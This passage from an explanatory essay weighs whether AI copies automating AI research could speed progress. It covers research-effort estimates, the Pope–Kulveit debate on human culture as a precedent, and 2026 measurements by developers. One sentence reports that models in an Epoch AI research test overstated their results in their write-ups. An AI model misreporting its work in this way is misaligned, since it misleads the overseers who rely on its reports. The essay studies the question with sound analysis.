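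The estimates may also be too high, because they measure research effort by counting authors, and computing power for experiments was growing quickly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to additional researchers must have come from additional experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a million copies would have to share the computing power that a smaller number of people had used to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train each new model an obstacle. But they argue that researchers have repeatedly found ways to run experiments and train models with less computing power, so copies might do the same. This would ease the shortage, though finding such methods would itself take research.

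Identical copies may also tend to have the same ideas, which would make λ lower for them than for people. If doubling the number of copies raises the rate of discovery by only 60 per cent, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.95, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. Eth and Davidson expect copies to duplicate less work than people do, because copies can coordinate more easily and share databases. That is plausible for dividing up a known list of experiments, but less so for thinking of new ones.

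### Developers could always copy weights

Software engineers could copy a neural network's weights at almost no cost long before language models existed. The AI progress that researchers have measured should therefore already include any effect of copying, and on this view there is no reason to expect copying to cause a further jump.

The recent history of AI supports the objection. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Copying weights was just as easy before April 2024 as afterwards, so it cannot explain the difference.

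The objection is convincing when copying spreads finished skills, but much less so when it adds researchers. A thousand copies of an image classifier from 2015 could label many photographs, but none could design a better classifier, so they added nothing to R. The cost of copying has stayed near zero while the skill in each copy has risen. Past progress can't include the gain from copying a capable AI researcher if no such model existed at the time.

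Pooling what copies learn after release would also be new. If copies spent 30 per cent of their effort rediscovering what other copies had already found, perfect pooling would make their work at most 1.4 times as fast, by the same formula as for people. The gain could be larger if copies also learned things nobody had known before, because ordinary use would then contribute to research.

Existing methods of merging and joint training fall well short of that. Pooling is a good reason to think the past might not be a reliable guide, but nobody has yet shown that it would bring a large gain.

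### Is human culture a precedent?

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability, sometimes called a "sharp left turn", often point to human evolution. Human brains changed little while people went from stone tools to science. If something comparable happened to AI, steady improvements in training might suddenly produce much faster progress.

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that humans made this jump because of a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn disappears when they die, and their offspring inherit only genes. By Pope's rough calculation, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture could pass on even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge would have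 accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution.

AI developers discard far less learning than this. Pope concedes that they train each new model from scratch, but notes that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. Eth and Davidson estimate that this computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, with one new model a year, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much computing power as the latest. Even if a developer could reuse all of that earlier training, the gain would be about 33 per cent, compared with Pope's factor of 100,000.

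This calculation leaves out what copies could learn while people use them. If a developer spent as much computing power on running its models as on training them, and the models currently learned nothing from being run, retaining everything might double the computing power that contributes to their learning. Doubling is still tiny compared with 100,000. But computing power is a crude measure of experience, and a model could learn things from a year of work in a shipyard that aren't in any text.

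Pope does not rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves, for example by running biological experiments. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the last. Eth and Davidson model the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Pope's argument is a reason not to use evolution as evidence for an explosion, but it does not weaken their case.

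Jan Kulveit's reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the account of evolution. Animals already had many ways to pass on what they had learned or built: young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which could provide a large capacity for imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that no other species did it.

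Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed first, possibly fire, symbolic language, or the ability to specialise and trade. Culture may also have worked as a search, with many brains trying ideas in parallel and the successful ideas outliving the people who had them. Some of these changes could have been sudden. Kulveit illustrates this with an imagined world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives an ancestor a large advantage. A species there could be well able to pass on knowledge and still make no progress until someone stumbled on the string. If human history was anything like that, it does not rule out a similar discontinuity in AI.

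Pope answered that the other channels between animal generations were full. A beaver benefits from its parents' dam, but the benefit is about the same in every generation and doesn't accumulate. Only human culture could carry a growing amount of knowledge, so only humans could turn fast learning into fast progress. Pope added that the jump may have needed other conditions too, but could not have happened unless a large amount of learning was being wasted, and that AI training wastes no comparable amount. Kulveit disagreed, arguing that the capacity for imitation looked ample, so something other than a full channel must have held other species back. Kulveit also thought a new form of language would be more like a software upgrade than a larger supply of data.

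Even the date of the jump is uncertain. One commenter on Kulveit's post notes that modern humans existed for some 300,000 years before developing farming and cities about 12,000 years ago, so the jump more likely came with farming than with the emergence of the species.

Kulveit is right that a single event with several possible causes is poor evidence about AI in either direction. Models of cumulative culture give another reason to doubt Pope's account, since in them a small improvement in copying can turn steady loss into steady accumulation, even without a huge reserve of wasted learning. But Pope's point about training still holds, because developers already copy weights exactly and lose nothing that a model learned in training. If AI still has a similar threshold to cross, it is more likely to lie in what AI models learn after release. Kulveit notes that GPT-4 could not carry a new idea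 from one chat to the next.

### What developers measured in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers were using AI for enough of their own research to try to measure the effect. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

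The formula for perfect transmission also applies here. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervising it takes time. Anthropic's August risk report is consistent with a figure of about this size. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

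If 50 per cent of research is automated, the same formula gives a speedup by a factor of 2. At 80 per cent the factor is 5, and at 99 per cent it is 100. Most of the potential gain therefore comes only when people do almost none of the work, and a company could automate half its research without seeing a dramatic acceleration.

Faster employees do not speed up progress in proportion, because experiments still need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how large the difference is. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, which implies employees working about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guesses that five times would do, and understands a model by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to imply about eight. If progress rises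 as a fixed power of employees' speed, these estimates give very different values for a fourfold gain:

| Estimate | Speed-up of employees needed to double progress | Effect of a fourfold speed-up on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times |

The dispute is also relevant to whether software progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. If labour contributes as little as these estimates imply, acceleration would require r to exceed 2.3 on Redwood Research's figure and 5.3 on Anthropic's. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4. The real thresholds should be lower, because overall progress includes gains from buying chips, which faster employees do not affect. Even so, r > 1 is not sufficient when experiments are scarce. Redwood Research doubts that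 employees became four times as productive and thinks better measurements are feasible.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and with more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise Codex caused. More experiments also may not lead to proportionately more discoveries.

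### Can the copies find anything new?

Copies count as researchers only if they can come up with ideas as well as carry them out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave leading models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the solution. They could spend thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments, and the best model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

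This is direct evidence that those models could not replace the people who invented the technique. But it covers only one invention, and a typical human researcher might not have found an equally good solution either. Newer models did better, though they already knew of the technique and still did not fully match it.

Results of this kind can also go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI systems' success rate on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In November, the evaluation organisation METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A low score on a demanding test is therefore a better guide to what models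 could do at the time than to what they will be able to do a year later.

The kind of discovery matters too. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* separates shallow improvements, which refine a known approach, from deep ones, which introduce a new approach. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people devised a new method, Muon, that cut the training time by 21 per cent. AI systems have beaten people at improving code. One made part of the software behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, at least 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Expert engineers found that it followed much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better.

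If copies mainly make shallow improvements, a million of them could quickly exhaust the improvements that existing methods allow, then have to wait until someone devises a new method. In the idea production function, this would appear as a high initial rate of discovery followed by a sharp fall in φ. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly identifies creativity and judgement as the main gaps. It leaves open how quickly training could close them, and says that even if they were closed, a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments could slow progress.
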